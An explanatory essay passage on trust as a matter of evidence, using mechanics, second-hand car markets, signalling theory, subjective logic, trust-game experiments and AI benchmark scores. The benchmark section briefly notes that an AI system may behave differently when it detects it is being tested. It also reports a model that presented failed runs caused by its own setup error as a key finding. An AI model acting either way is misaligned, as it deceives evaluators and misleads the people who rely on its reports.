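| 10 | 14/20 = 0.70 | −0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 90 | 86/100 = 0.86 | −0.04 | 32/100 = 0.32 | +0.02 |

She underestimates the good mechanic and overestimates the bad one, though she has made no mistake in reasoning. Both errors shrink at the same rate, because the formula rearranges to

gap = (a + b) / (a + b + n) × (prior belief − actual trustworthiness)

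With a + b = 10, ten repairs halve the gap and ninety cut it to a tenth of its original size. A driver with a Beta(50, 50) prior also starts at 0.5, but she holds that belief more firmly and needs a hundred repairs to halve the gap.

People with little information stay close to their prior, so they underestimate trustees who are better than they expected and overestimate those who are worse. The pattern of errors therefore depends on the prior. A driver whose prior is 0.95 overestimates both mechanics, and one whose prior is 0.2 underestimates both.

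These errors remain even when a newcomer's prior is correct for the town as a whole. If a third of the garages repair 90 per cent of cars properly and the rest repair 30 per cent, the average is 50 per cent. A newcomer who gives every garage a 0.5 chance of repairing her car properly has calibrated beliefs, but they don't discriminate between good and bad garages. With a trust threshold of 0.6, she will turn down every garage, although a good one would be worth 1.5 to her on average (using the earlier stakes of B = 2 and L = 3). If she is stranded at night and her threshold falls to 0.4, she will accept any garage, and a bad one will leave her 0.5 worse off on average than staying put.

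How quickly she learns depends on what else she knows. If she starts from Beta(5, 5), three good repairs in a row raise her belief to 8/13, or 0.62, which is just enough for her to hire the mechanic. If she knew that the town had only those two kinds of garage, the same three repairs would raise it to about 0.86, because a bad garage would be unlikely to do three good repairs in a row. Either way, she has to hear about the repairs, and she may never hear about them if she only learns about mechanics by hiring them.

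Small samples also mislead by chance. A mechanic who succeeds 90 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of botching three or more of his next ten repairs. A driver who starts from Beta(5, 5) and sees such a run will estimate the mechanic's success rate at 0.6 or lower.

The model also quantifies Hardin's point about early experience. Suppose one person has a prior of Beta(2, 8) after bad luck with other people, and another has a prior of Beta(8, 2) after good luck. Each sees the good mechanic repair nine out of ten cars. The unlucky person then estimates his reliability at 0.55 and refuses to hire him at a threshold of 0.6, while the lucky person estimates it at 0.85. The lucky person is the one at risk from the bad mechanic, because her prior mean of 0.8 is well above the threshold. Her estimate falls below it only after about seven repairs at his usual rate.

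Some evidence suggests that a hard start in life has lasting effects on trust. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* describes research in which people with higher cognitive ability trusted others more, but the link was only about half as strong among people from disadvantaged backgrounds. The suggested explanation is that clever children easily learn the benefits of trusting others in a stable neighbourhood, but see less cooperation to learn from in a harsh one. People in harsh neighbourhoods may really be less trustworthy, though, in which case the children's lower trust could be accurate.

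Experiments have found that people also make this kind of error because they give too little weight to the trustee's temptation to betray them. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, had 57 students play the trusting side of a game in which a partner could share the proceeds or keep most of them. Some of the students had to move a mouse over boxes to see what each player stood to gain. In 31 per cent of rounds, they skipped at least one of the two payoffs that showed how tempting betrayal was for the partner, but they skipped information about their own risk in only 15 per cent. Temptation was strongly correlated with whether partners shared (−0.81) but much less with whether the students trusted them (−0.41). In a second experiment, trustors realised that temptation made betrayal more likely but underestimated by how much.

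Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when a partner is unlikely to reciprocate and too little when a partner is likely to. The Beta model predicts this pattern for people who have little evidence, but the students in this study could have seen the evidence by moving a mouse, and they mostly looked at their own gains and losses instead. So the pattern by itself doesn't show that information was scarce.

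### When good sellers leave

The Beta model treats the mechanics' trustworthiness as fixed. In a market, though, trustees respond to what people believe about them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), used second-hand cars to show how this can drive good cars off the market. An owner gradually learns how good her car is, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price reflects the quality of the average car and is too low for the owner of a good one, so she keeps hers. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

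In Akerlof's worked example, no cars are sold. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. Suppose buyers first offer 1.5, the value to them of an average car. Owners of cars better than 1.5 refuse. The remaining cars have an average quality of 0.75, so they are worth only 1.125 to a buyer. If buyers offer 1.125, the average quality drops to 0.56 and the cars are worth 0.84 to them. At any price p up to 2, the cars for sale have an average quality of p/2 and are worth 0.75p to buyers, so buyers lose by paying p. Without sales, an average gain of 0.5 per car is lost, because a car of average quality is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer.

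The buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer at each price, but they can't tell how good each car is. They therefore underestimate the better cars and overestimate the worse ones, as the driver did with her two mechanics. Because buyers won't pay what the better cars are worth, the owners of those cars don't sell. Anyone who inspected the remaining cars would find that the buyers' low expectations were correct.

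Akerlof described these as economic models in which trust is important, and he applied them well beyond cars. An insurer, for example, can't see how healthy applicants are. If it raises premiums to cover the sick, healthier people drop out and the remaining customers cost more to insure. He cited a 1956 US survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 but 31 per cent of those over 65. Retirement may account for part of the drop, since most people with medical insurance had group coverage, which usually came with a job.

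In the worked example, the good sellers leave because they know more about their cars than buyers do. When Akerlof assumes instead that owners know no more than buyers about individual cars, owners will sell at any price above 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5, so trade returns and the good sellers stay.

The market can survive if the gains from trade are large or if quality doesn't vary much. If buyers valued cars at two and a half times their quality, a price of 2 would bring every car onto the market, and the average one would be worth 2.5 to its buyer. If quality ranged from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, that price would again do so, and the average car would be worth 2.25. The market can also survive if owners have to sell whatever they have, as a family moving abroad might, because their good cars keep the average up.

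Someone may also supply the missing information. In Akerlof's account, a merchant who can identify and guarantee good cars can profit by up to the difference between what a car is worth to its buyer and to its owner. A garage can similarly promise to redo any failed repair for free. The promise reduces the driver's possible loss, and it costs the bad mechanic seven times as much as the good one, because 70 per cent of his repairs fail, compared with 10 per cent of the good mechanic's.

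### Even odds and no idea

All these calculations describe a belief with a single number. Economists usually do the same, according to Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, assuming that people attach subjective probabilities to what others will do and that such probabilities can represent every belief relevant to a decision. But a driver who knows that a mechanic botched 49 of his last 98 repairs and a driver who has never heard of him may both put his chance of success at 0.5, though only the first has any basis for that number.

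Subjective logic, a system developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, can record the difference. As Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, set it out, an opinion consists of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which always add up to 1. It also includes a base rate (a), which works like a prior. The estimated chance of success is

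E = b + a·u

With a base rate of 0.5, someone with b = 0.5, d = 0.5 and u = 0 has the same estimate, 0.5, as someone with b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1.

Jøsang turns a track record of r successes and s failures into an opinion with belief r / (r + s + 2), disbelief s / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty 2 / (r + s + 2). With a base rate of 0.5, this gives the same estimates as a Beta(1, 1) prior.

| What the driver knows | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Estimate after one more good repair |
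| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 good repairs in 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 49 good repairs in 98 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

For a single repair with fixed stakes, all three drivers should make the same choice, because it depends only on whether the estimate meets the trust threshold. But the driver who knows nothing has much more reason to call a former customer first, since one good report could change her mind.

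A long track record can also stop being informative when circumstances change. Cerutti and colleagues imagine a military analyst who relies on a sensor known to fail occasionally. If engineers have just serviced it, he can go by its record. If a sandstorm has just passed, and the sensor usually fails after sandstorms, he should disbelieve the reading. If the sensor is in enemy territory, where someone may have tampered with it, Cerutti and colleagues think he should be completely uncertain about the reading, however good the record. They found that none of eleven existing operations in subjective logic gave all the results they wanted, so they devised a new one. They also required that the circumstances never raise belief above what the record supports, which is prudent but doesn't suit a case such as a sensor that works better in the cold, whose readings deserve more belief in winter than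 its yearly record suggests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers also separate distrust from the mere absence of trust. In subjective logic, a driver who has suspended trust in an unfamiliar garage has high uncertainty, while a driver who distrusts it has high disbelief. Both may drive past, so the owner can't tell them apart by counting lost customers. His repair records might be enough to win over the driver who has suspended trust, but the driver who distrusts him already has evidence against him that the owner would have to outweigh.

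### Where the prior comes from

Someone who suspends trust may still have to act. When uncertainty is 1, her estimate equals the base rate, so the source of the base rate determines what she does.

When people know little about someone, their beliefs depend partly on a general disposition to trust, some of which may come from their own character. *Trust Puzzles*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes research suggesting that highly trustworthy people assume others are like them, so they trust too readily and get cheated more often. Untrustworthy people make the same assumption, so they avoid being cheated but pass up too many good opportunities. Both groups did worse than people of roughly average trustworthiness, and the researchers estimated that too much or too little trust could reduce income by about as much as not going to college. People probably do learn something about human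 nature from themselves, but one person is a very small sample.

People also base their priors on stereotypes. Akerlof argued that an employer who refuses to hire members of a minority group may be maximising profit rather than acting from prejudice, because he uses race as a statistic for schooling and ability that he can't observe. This argument depends on the employer being right about the group average, which a stereotype can easily get wrong. Even a correct average underrates the group's better members, as the newcomer's 0.5 underrated the good garages. If the members of a group can do a job well half the time on average, an applicant who could do it well 90 per cent of the time starts the interview with a gap of −0.4 between the employer's belief and the facts.

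Akerlof also saw that judging workers only by their group weakens their incentive to train, because a worker who trains hard raises the group's average very slightly and gains almost nothing herself. Fewer people then have a reason to train, and employers' low estimate of the group may come true. He thought school grades could help employers judge individuals better, but only if employers believed the grades. He noted that pupils at unreliable schools in poor districts had no such grades to show employers.

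When the trustee is a machine, people also rely on assumptions about how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, working with Tavern Research, surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analysed their answers to a question about what a chatbot does when someone asks it something.

| What people thought the chatbot was doing | Share of US adults |
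| --- | --- |
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

Guessing the next words is the best of the four descriptions. The idea of looking things up is partly right, because many chatbots can search the web, but they still compose their answers word by word after searching. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27 per cent choosing the right description and 44 per cent choosing the database. Using a chatbot gives people plenty of evidence about its answers but little about how it produces them.

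These assumptions affect which failures people expect. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database may expect it either to find the answer or to report that there isn't one, and so may not watch for made-up answers. Only 51 per cent of the people surveyed knew that chatbots can make things up. The analysis suggests that thinking of chatbots as databases leads people to trust them more than they should. This is plausible, but the reported figures don't compare trust between people who think of chatbots this way and people who don't.

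Other polls suggest the link can't be very simple. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21 per cent of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and 76 per cent only some of the time or hardly ever. Unless opinion changed a great deal in the seven months between the polls, many people who picture a database must also doubt what comes out of it. They may think the database is out of date, or that the company behind it chose what went in.

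People can also become surer of a prior without making it more accurate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, in which 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and on average they got 48 per cent right, about what they would have scored by guessing. Among people who used AI every day, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but the average score was 49 per cent. Daily users may have been more confident to begin with, so the survey can't show that using AI raised their confidence. In the terms of subjective logic, they reported much less uncertainty than other people while knowing hardly any more.

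## What happens when the information is false or selected?

A driver can have plenty of evidence about a mechanic and still be wrong about him, because the mechanic may have produced the evidence. Suppose half the garages in a town are trustworthy and always do the job properly, while the rest never do. Ninety per cent of the trustworthy garages display a trade association's plaque, and 10 per cent of the others display a fake one. Out of 100 garages, 45 trustworthy and 5 untrustworthy ones have a plaque, so a driver who sees one should put the chance that the garage is trustworthy at 45/50, or 0.90.

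Then fake plaques become cheap, and 80 per cent of the untrustworthy garages put one up. Now 45 trustworthy garages and 40 untrustworthy ones have a plaque, so the chance that a garage with a plaque is trustworthy falls to 45/85, or 0.53. A driver who hasn't noticed the fakes still believes it is 0.90.

| What the driver sees | Chance the garage is trustworthy if 10% of the others copy | Chance if 80% copy | Gap for a driver who hasn't noticed the change |
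| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plaque | 0.90 | 0.53 | +0.37 |
| No plaque | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |

The copying also makes her too suspicious of garages without a plaque. When few impostors had plaques, not having one was strong evidence against a garage. Now that most impostors have them, a third of the garages without one are trustworthy, but she still thinks only a tenth are.

With a trust threshold of 0.6 and the earlier stakes of B = 2 and L = 3, a driver loses 0.35 on average each time she relies on a plaque. If she knows about the fakes, she will avoid every garage in town, including the honest ones whose owners paid for real plaques. Relying on a plaque would still have been worthwhile if fewer than 60 per cent of the untrustworthy garages had copied it.

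### Why some signs are hard to fake

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta (2001), in *Trust in Signs*, describe a second problem of trust, which is that people who judge a trustee by visible signs also have to decide whether to trust the signs. A sign separates the two kinds of trustee perfectly if every trustworthy one gains more than he loses by showing it and every impostor would lose more than he gained. If some impostors would also gain more than they lost, the sign is weaker evidence. If showing it is as easy for impostors as for honest people, as with a confident tone of voice, they can all copy it and the trustor learns nothing from it.

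The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to those they believe are less productive. Each unit of schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and a less productive worker 1, in money and effort, and teaches nothing useful for the job. Suppose employers believe that workers with at least 1.5 units of schooling are productive and that the rest are less productive. A less productive worker would be left with 0.5 if she got that much schooling, so she goes without and takes 1. A productive worker would be left with 1.25, so she gets the schooling. The employers' beliefs about both are therefore correct.

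Making beliefs accurate can leave people worse off, though. If half the workers are more productive than the rest and nobody can go to school, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups are then better off than when schooling revealed which workers were more productive.

The promise to redo failed repairs for free works the same way. Suppose each customer it attracts brings in £60 of profit before any repeat work, and each repeat repair costs the garage £200. A mechanic who botches one repair in ten keeps £40 per customer on average, while one who botches seven in ten loses £80, so he shouldn't make the promise if he has to honour it. But if he can get away with refusing more than 57 per cent of the claims, the promise becomes profitable for him too.

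A sign of trustworthiness can be informative even if it is easy for an honest person to give, as long as it is riskier for a dishonest one. For example, a good mechanic loses very little by letting customers watch the repair, while a cheat who fits used parts risks being caught.

### True reports that someone has chosen

Evidence can also mislead when it is true but selected. Suppose a mechanic who repairs only 30 per cent of cars properly has had 100 customers, and he shows a driver 20 genuine letters from satisfied ones. If she starts from the Beta(5, 5) prior and counts the letters as 20 randomly chosen repairs that all went well, her estimate rises from 0.50 to 25/30, or 0.83, and her gap is +0.53.

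Her mistake is to ignore how the letters reached her. A mechanic who repairs 90 per cent of cars properly could also have found 20 happy customers among his 100, and he would have shown her the same letters. Because the letters are equally likely from either mechanic, they shouldn't change her belief. She learns much more if she finds out how many customers he has had. If he has had 22, at least 20 of 22 repairs went well, and an estimate of about 0.78 is reasonable.

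### Honest signals and hidden reasons

The trustees discussed so far give signs in order to be trusted, but an honest trustee also has to tell people when not to rely on him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones holds in *Trustworthiness* (2012) that when someone is counting on a trustworthy person to do something, she finds that a compelling reason to do it. In the same work, Jones also describes a more demanding ideal, rich trustworthiness, which requires a person to be willing and able to signal reliably what others can count on her for.

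Suppose a mechanic repairs nine in ten sets of brakes properly but only three in ten gearboxes. A driver who knows his brake work may expect his gearbox work to be as good. This gives her a gap of +0.6, which she has little chance of noticing. The mechanic can remove the gap by sending her to another garage for gearbox repairs. Honest signalling can also correct undertrust, since a mechanic who is good with gearboxes but never says so will lose that work to other garages.

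Turning down work is fairly convincing because the mechanic gives up money that a cheat would want. But a swindler planning something bigger might turn down a small job to win a customer's confidence. Jones's ideal rules out this signal, because the swindler wants the customer to count on him for something he won't do.

Jones also points out that two people may count on someone for incompatible things, so being trustworthy to one means being untrustworthy to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an objection to treating trustworthiness as a virtue. Honest signalling can prevent some of these conflicts. A mechanic with one free hour on Friday can tell the second driver who asks for it that it is taken, before she starts to depend on him.

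In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier proposed a moral test of whether trust would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on. Suppose a driver relies on her mechanic's fear of the licensing inspector, and the mechanic relies on her coming back every year. They could tell each other this and carry on. If he instead relies on her not knowing what brake pads cost, the arrangement ends when she finds out.

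A harder case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. They don't know this, and they would not call him trustworthy if they did. The case is an objection to Hardin's later theory, which says that trustworthy people consider others' interests because they want to keep the relationship going. The women's relationship with their employer also fails Baier's test. Yet if they expect decent treatment and get it, their belief about his conduct is accurate. They are wrong only about his reasons, which could matter a great deal if his interests change.

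Baier's test does not measure how likely a trustee is to perform. It is also hard for a trustor to apply, because the arrangements that fail it often depend on her not knowing what the other party is relying on. She can still ask herself what she would least like to discover.

### Believing a source in part

Someone who suspects that a report is false can still take it partly into account. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, work out how a reasonable person does this. They start from what a source claims about its own accuracy, which they call an information structure. It specifies how likely each report is in each possible state of the world. For example, a garage might claim that its brake test gives the result "replace" for 80 per cent of cars that need new brakes and 20 per cent of cars that don't.

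A driver who trusts the garage completely uses those figures. If she trusts it only partly, she also has another theory of where the verdict comes from, and she mixes the two:

P(report) = τ × P(report if the claim is true) + (1 − τ) × P(report if the other theory is true)

Here τ (tau) is her trust in the claim, from 0 to 1. She works out this mixture for cars that need new brakes and for cars that don't, and then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

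Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her brakes need replacing and an even chance that the garage is honest, so τ = 0.5. She assumes that a dishonest garage tells everyone to replace their brakes. The probability that the garage tells her to replace hers is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if they need it and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if they don't. If it does tell her to replace them, her belief that they need it becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.60.

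| The garage's verdict | Belief that the brakes need replacing, with complete trust | The same belief, with trust of 0.5 | Trust in the garage afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Replace" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| "They're fine" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

If the garage says "replace", she changes her belief less than its figures would justify. She also trusts the garage less, because a dishonest garage would be more likely than an honest one to say that. She can take "they're fine" at face value, since she believes a dishonest garage would never say it. Noor and Yang describe a similar strategic sender, who announces the same accuracy as a truthful one, much as some garages put up fake plaques, but always sends the report that serves his own purpose.

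How surprising a report is also matters. Noor and Yang imagine a text message from a sibling's number asking for money, which might come from a scammer. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the sibling needs help. A sibling who often texts would send such a message 80 per cent of the time if in need and 10 per cent if not. A recipient who trusts the message completely puts the chance of need at 67 per cent. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the number is in the hands of a scammer, who would certainly ask for money, her estimate is 52 per cent.

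If the sibling hardly ever texts, so that both percentages are a hundred times smaller (0.8% and 0.1%), someone with complete trust still arrives at 0.67, because such a message is still eight times as likely when the sibling is in need. But a message this unlikely from the sibling probably came from the scammer, so the cautious recipient's trust that it is genuine drops from 0.9 to 0.02. Her estimate that the sibling is in need ends up at only 0.21, close to where it started. If lending to a sibling in need is worth +1 and lending to one who isn't is worth −1, she should lend to a sibling who texts often but not to one who rarely does.

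Noor and Yang acknowledge that the opposite response is also possible, since an odd text from someone who always phones might suggest an emergency.

Noor and Yang also prove a more general result. For someone who trusts a source completely, only the relative likelihood of a report in different states matters, so making the report rarer by the same proportion in every state changes nothing. Noor and Yang drop this property, keep the other standard rules of rational updating, and show that the person must then behave as if she were mixing the stated information structure with an alternative. So people who barely change their minds after a report may look like poor reasoners when they are responding sensibly to a source they doubt.

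Some experimental evidence fits this. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment in which people changed their beliefs less, on average, when the signal was rarer in both states. They cite another in which 95 per cent of people behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the information structure. Neither result shows that people's doubts were correct.

People who partly trust a source can also keep disagreeing after they hear the same report from it. Suppose two drivers each give a garage a 0.5 chance of testing brakes as it claims, with a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, and a 0.5 chance of tossing a coin instead. The first driver is 90 per cent sure that a car needs new brakes, and the second thinks the chance is 10 per cent. When the garage recommends replacing them, the first driver's trust in the garage rises to 0.60 and the second's falls to 0.34. Both have updated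 correctly, but each trusts the garage more only if it agrees with what she already believed. If the garage does test brakes as it claims, the first driver's trust in it has become more accurate and the second's less accurate.

Noor and Yang hold τ fixed whatever the source claims about itself. This assumption suits a source whose claims are all about equally believable. A garage that claims never to make a mistake probably deserves less trust than one that claims to be right 80 per cent of the time, and their formula doesn't cover that difference.

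### Benchmark scores as evidence

People who want to know what an AI system can do often look at its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. An accurate score can still mislead someone who uses it to judge a different kind of work.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, and none of the six models fully met the standard on any task. Someone who inferred from the tie that both models would score 73.5 per cent, the midpoint, would overestimate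 GPT-6.2 Astra by 8.5 points and underestimate Fable 5.2 by the same amount.

The tie had been a better guide a month earlier. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks. Their index scores were close, at 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. But the overall scores concealed a difference between subjects, as Lee pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra had a record 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the model with the lower score in software engineering.

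Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI systems instead of comparing AI with people. They tend to include tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark. This training has the same effect as the fake plaques, because a high score is weaker evidence of ability once a weak model can get one too. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test.

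An easily graded benchmark might miss the kind of mistake GPT-6 Astra made in one of Epoch's tasks. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran, but the conclusion was wrong, and somebody had to understand the experiment to notice the mistake.

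Epoch's scores are easy to misread too. Meeting 65 per cent of the requirements doesn't mean a model has done 65 per cent of the job, because it may have met the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The choice of tasks also lowers the average score. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but scores on the remaining tasks understate how much of Epoch's work a model can handle.

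A different set of real-work tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206-task benchmark, though they rated it poorly at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A hospital or a town council could reasonably disregard both rankings and test the models on its own paperwork.

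### How long a task can an AI do?

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures an AI model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

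A model that succeeds at only half the tasks that take a person 27 hours is too unreliable at that length for someone with a trust threshold of 0.6, but the 27-hour figure is easily misread as meaning that the model can do 27 hours' worth of human work. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of human work in a task. The model would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of only about 23 minutes.

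Many people also see the result without its definition. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The benchmark measured software tasks, so it can't support such a broad conclusion by itself.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark figures greatly overstate what AI does inside the companies that build it. He compared estimated task lengths with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out at roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

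For these comparisons, Naam used horizons estimated from scores on Epoch's index instead of METR's own measurements, so any error in the conversion carries over into his ratios. He discusses this objection, along with the possibilities that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the others and that some of the tasks inside the companies were impossible. But even if the conversion made the horizons ten times too long, the corrected horizons would still be three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

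METR's results support part of Naam's case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and improving its tests.

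They differ more over how fast AI is improving at messy work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Naam replies that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. The companies' records are probably the better guide for someone deciding today whether to give an AI a long, poorly defined research job, because the records come from that kind of work. If a computer can check the result, METR's horizon is more relevant.

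However, the companies choose which records to publish. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose how far its findings depended on redacted evidence.

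That disclosure puts readers in a better position than the driver with the 20 letters, because they know that something is missing. But they can't tell whether the missing evidence would raise or lower their estimate of what AI is doing at Anthropic. They might still be unsure after seeing it, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

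## Does experience correct mistaken trust?

Anyone who doubts a garage's plaque, or a company's choice of published figures, can try the garage or the product. Nobody else selects the evidence a trustor gets this way, but her own choices limit it, because she usually learns how a trustee behaves only when she trusts him. A driver who hires a cheat finds out when her brakes fail, but if she turns away an honest mechanic, she never learns that he would have done a good repair. This selective feedback can leave her too suspicious for years.

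### The strangers nobody trusted

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether selective feedback could explain why people think worse of strangers than the strangers deserve. The figures here come from Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*. The 120 participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided for each stranger whether to keep €7.50 or hand it over. Money handed over grew to €30, and the stranger could give half back or keep it all. A participant who handed over the money therefore stood to gain or lose €7.50, so the trust threshold was 0.5.

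Participants expected 52 per cent of the strangers to share the money, but 80 per cent did. Offering participants money for accurate estimates did not remove this gap of 28 percentage points.

One group learned what every stranger had chosen, including the strangers to whom they had refused to hand over the money. A second group learned this only after handing the money over, as usually happens in life, and a third learned nothing. Everyone then estimated again. The group with full feedback now put the figure at 71 per cent and handed over the money 70.1 per cent of the time. The other two groups still didn't realise that they were too pessimistic.

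Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that full feedback eliminated the bias, but Dean's figures show that it shrank by about two thirds, from −0.28 to −0.09. People who saw every outcome could have counted that about 45 of the 56 strangers shared, yet they remained somewhat pessimistic.

Selective feedback taught people surprisingly little. Suppose a participant trusted 28 of the 56 strangers. Even if she chose them at random, about 22 would have shared, so she should have learned that strangers were more trustworthy than she thought. Perhaps she credited her own judgment instead. If she assumed that she had picked out the honest ones, and that only 7 of the 28 she refused would have shared, her overall estimate would be 29 out of 56, or 52 per cent, the same as when she began. The experiment doesn't show whether participants reasoned this way,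 but such reasoning would explain why they had to see the people they had turned away behave well before they learned much.

Players are reliably pessimistic in games of this kind. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of trustees share, and that players underestimate this by about 20 to 30 per cent. They ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and every group underestimated trustworthiness by at least 15 per cent. However, these games are anonymous and played for modest sums, and how well people behave in them depends on the setting. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer note in *Trust versus Rationality* that fewer people honoured trust when the decision to trust was completely private. So the games can't establish that people are too suspicious of garages.

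Dunning and colleagues also found that people trust more often than their beliefs justify. In two earlier studies, players expected 45 and 59 per cent of partners to share. Given the odds they said they would need to gamble the same money, only 30 per cent of players should have trusted their partner, but 64 and 56 per cent did, apparently because they felt it would be insulting to treat a stranger as dishonest. They probably also learned something by trusting, since a person who trusts strangers sees outcomes that she would miss if she trusted only when the odds were good enough for a gamble.

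Fetchenhauer and colleagues then turned to repeated games, in which trustees can also change their behaviour. According to Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, they hypothesised that trust and trustworthiness would decline together when players learned nothing about each other's choices, and rise together when players were informed. They plausibly explain the expected decline by suggesting that people whom nobody trusts may see no point in being trustworthy, which would make the low opinion of them accurate. Players' feelings may also matter. *The spiral of distrust* (2017), which used a six-round game, found that anger and a tendency to repay bad treatment predicted whether people cooperated. An angry player might stop trusting a partner even if she still thinks he will probably behave well next time.

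### One early failure

A trustor can keep a mistaken belief even if she is calm and reasons correctly. Suppose a driver has a Beta(4, 2) prior about a mechanic, so she puts his chance of doing a proper repair at 4/6, or 0.67. She hires him only while her belief is above 0.6. He actually succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so he has a 20 per cent chance of botching the first job. If he does, her belief falls to 4/7, or 0.57, and she stops going to him. She learns only from repairs she pays for, so her belief stays at 0.57.

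If she could have watched his next ten repairs for other customers, and eight had gone well, her belief would have risen to 12/17, or 0.71, and she would have gone back.

A good first repair doesn't guarantee that she'll stay, because two failures in a row could still push her belief below the threshold. If she needs repairs indefinitely, the chance that she eventually gives up on him is about 32 per cent. Of a thousand drivers with the same prior, about 680 would keep using him and learn that he succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The other 320 would leave with beliefs between 0.55 and 0.6. The average belief in town would settle at about 0.73, although nobody had reasoned incorrectly.

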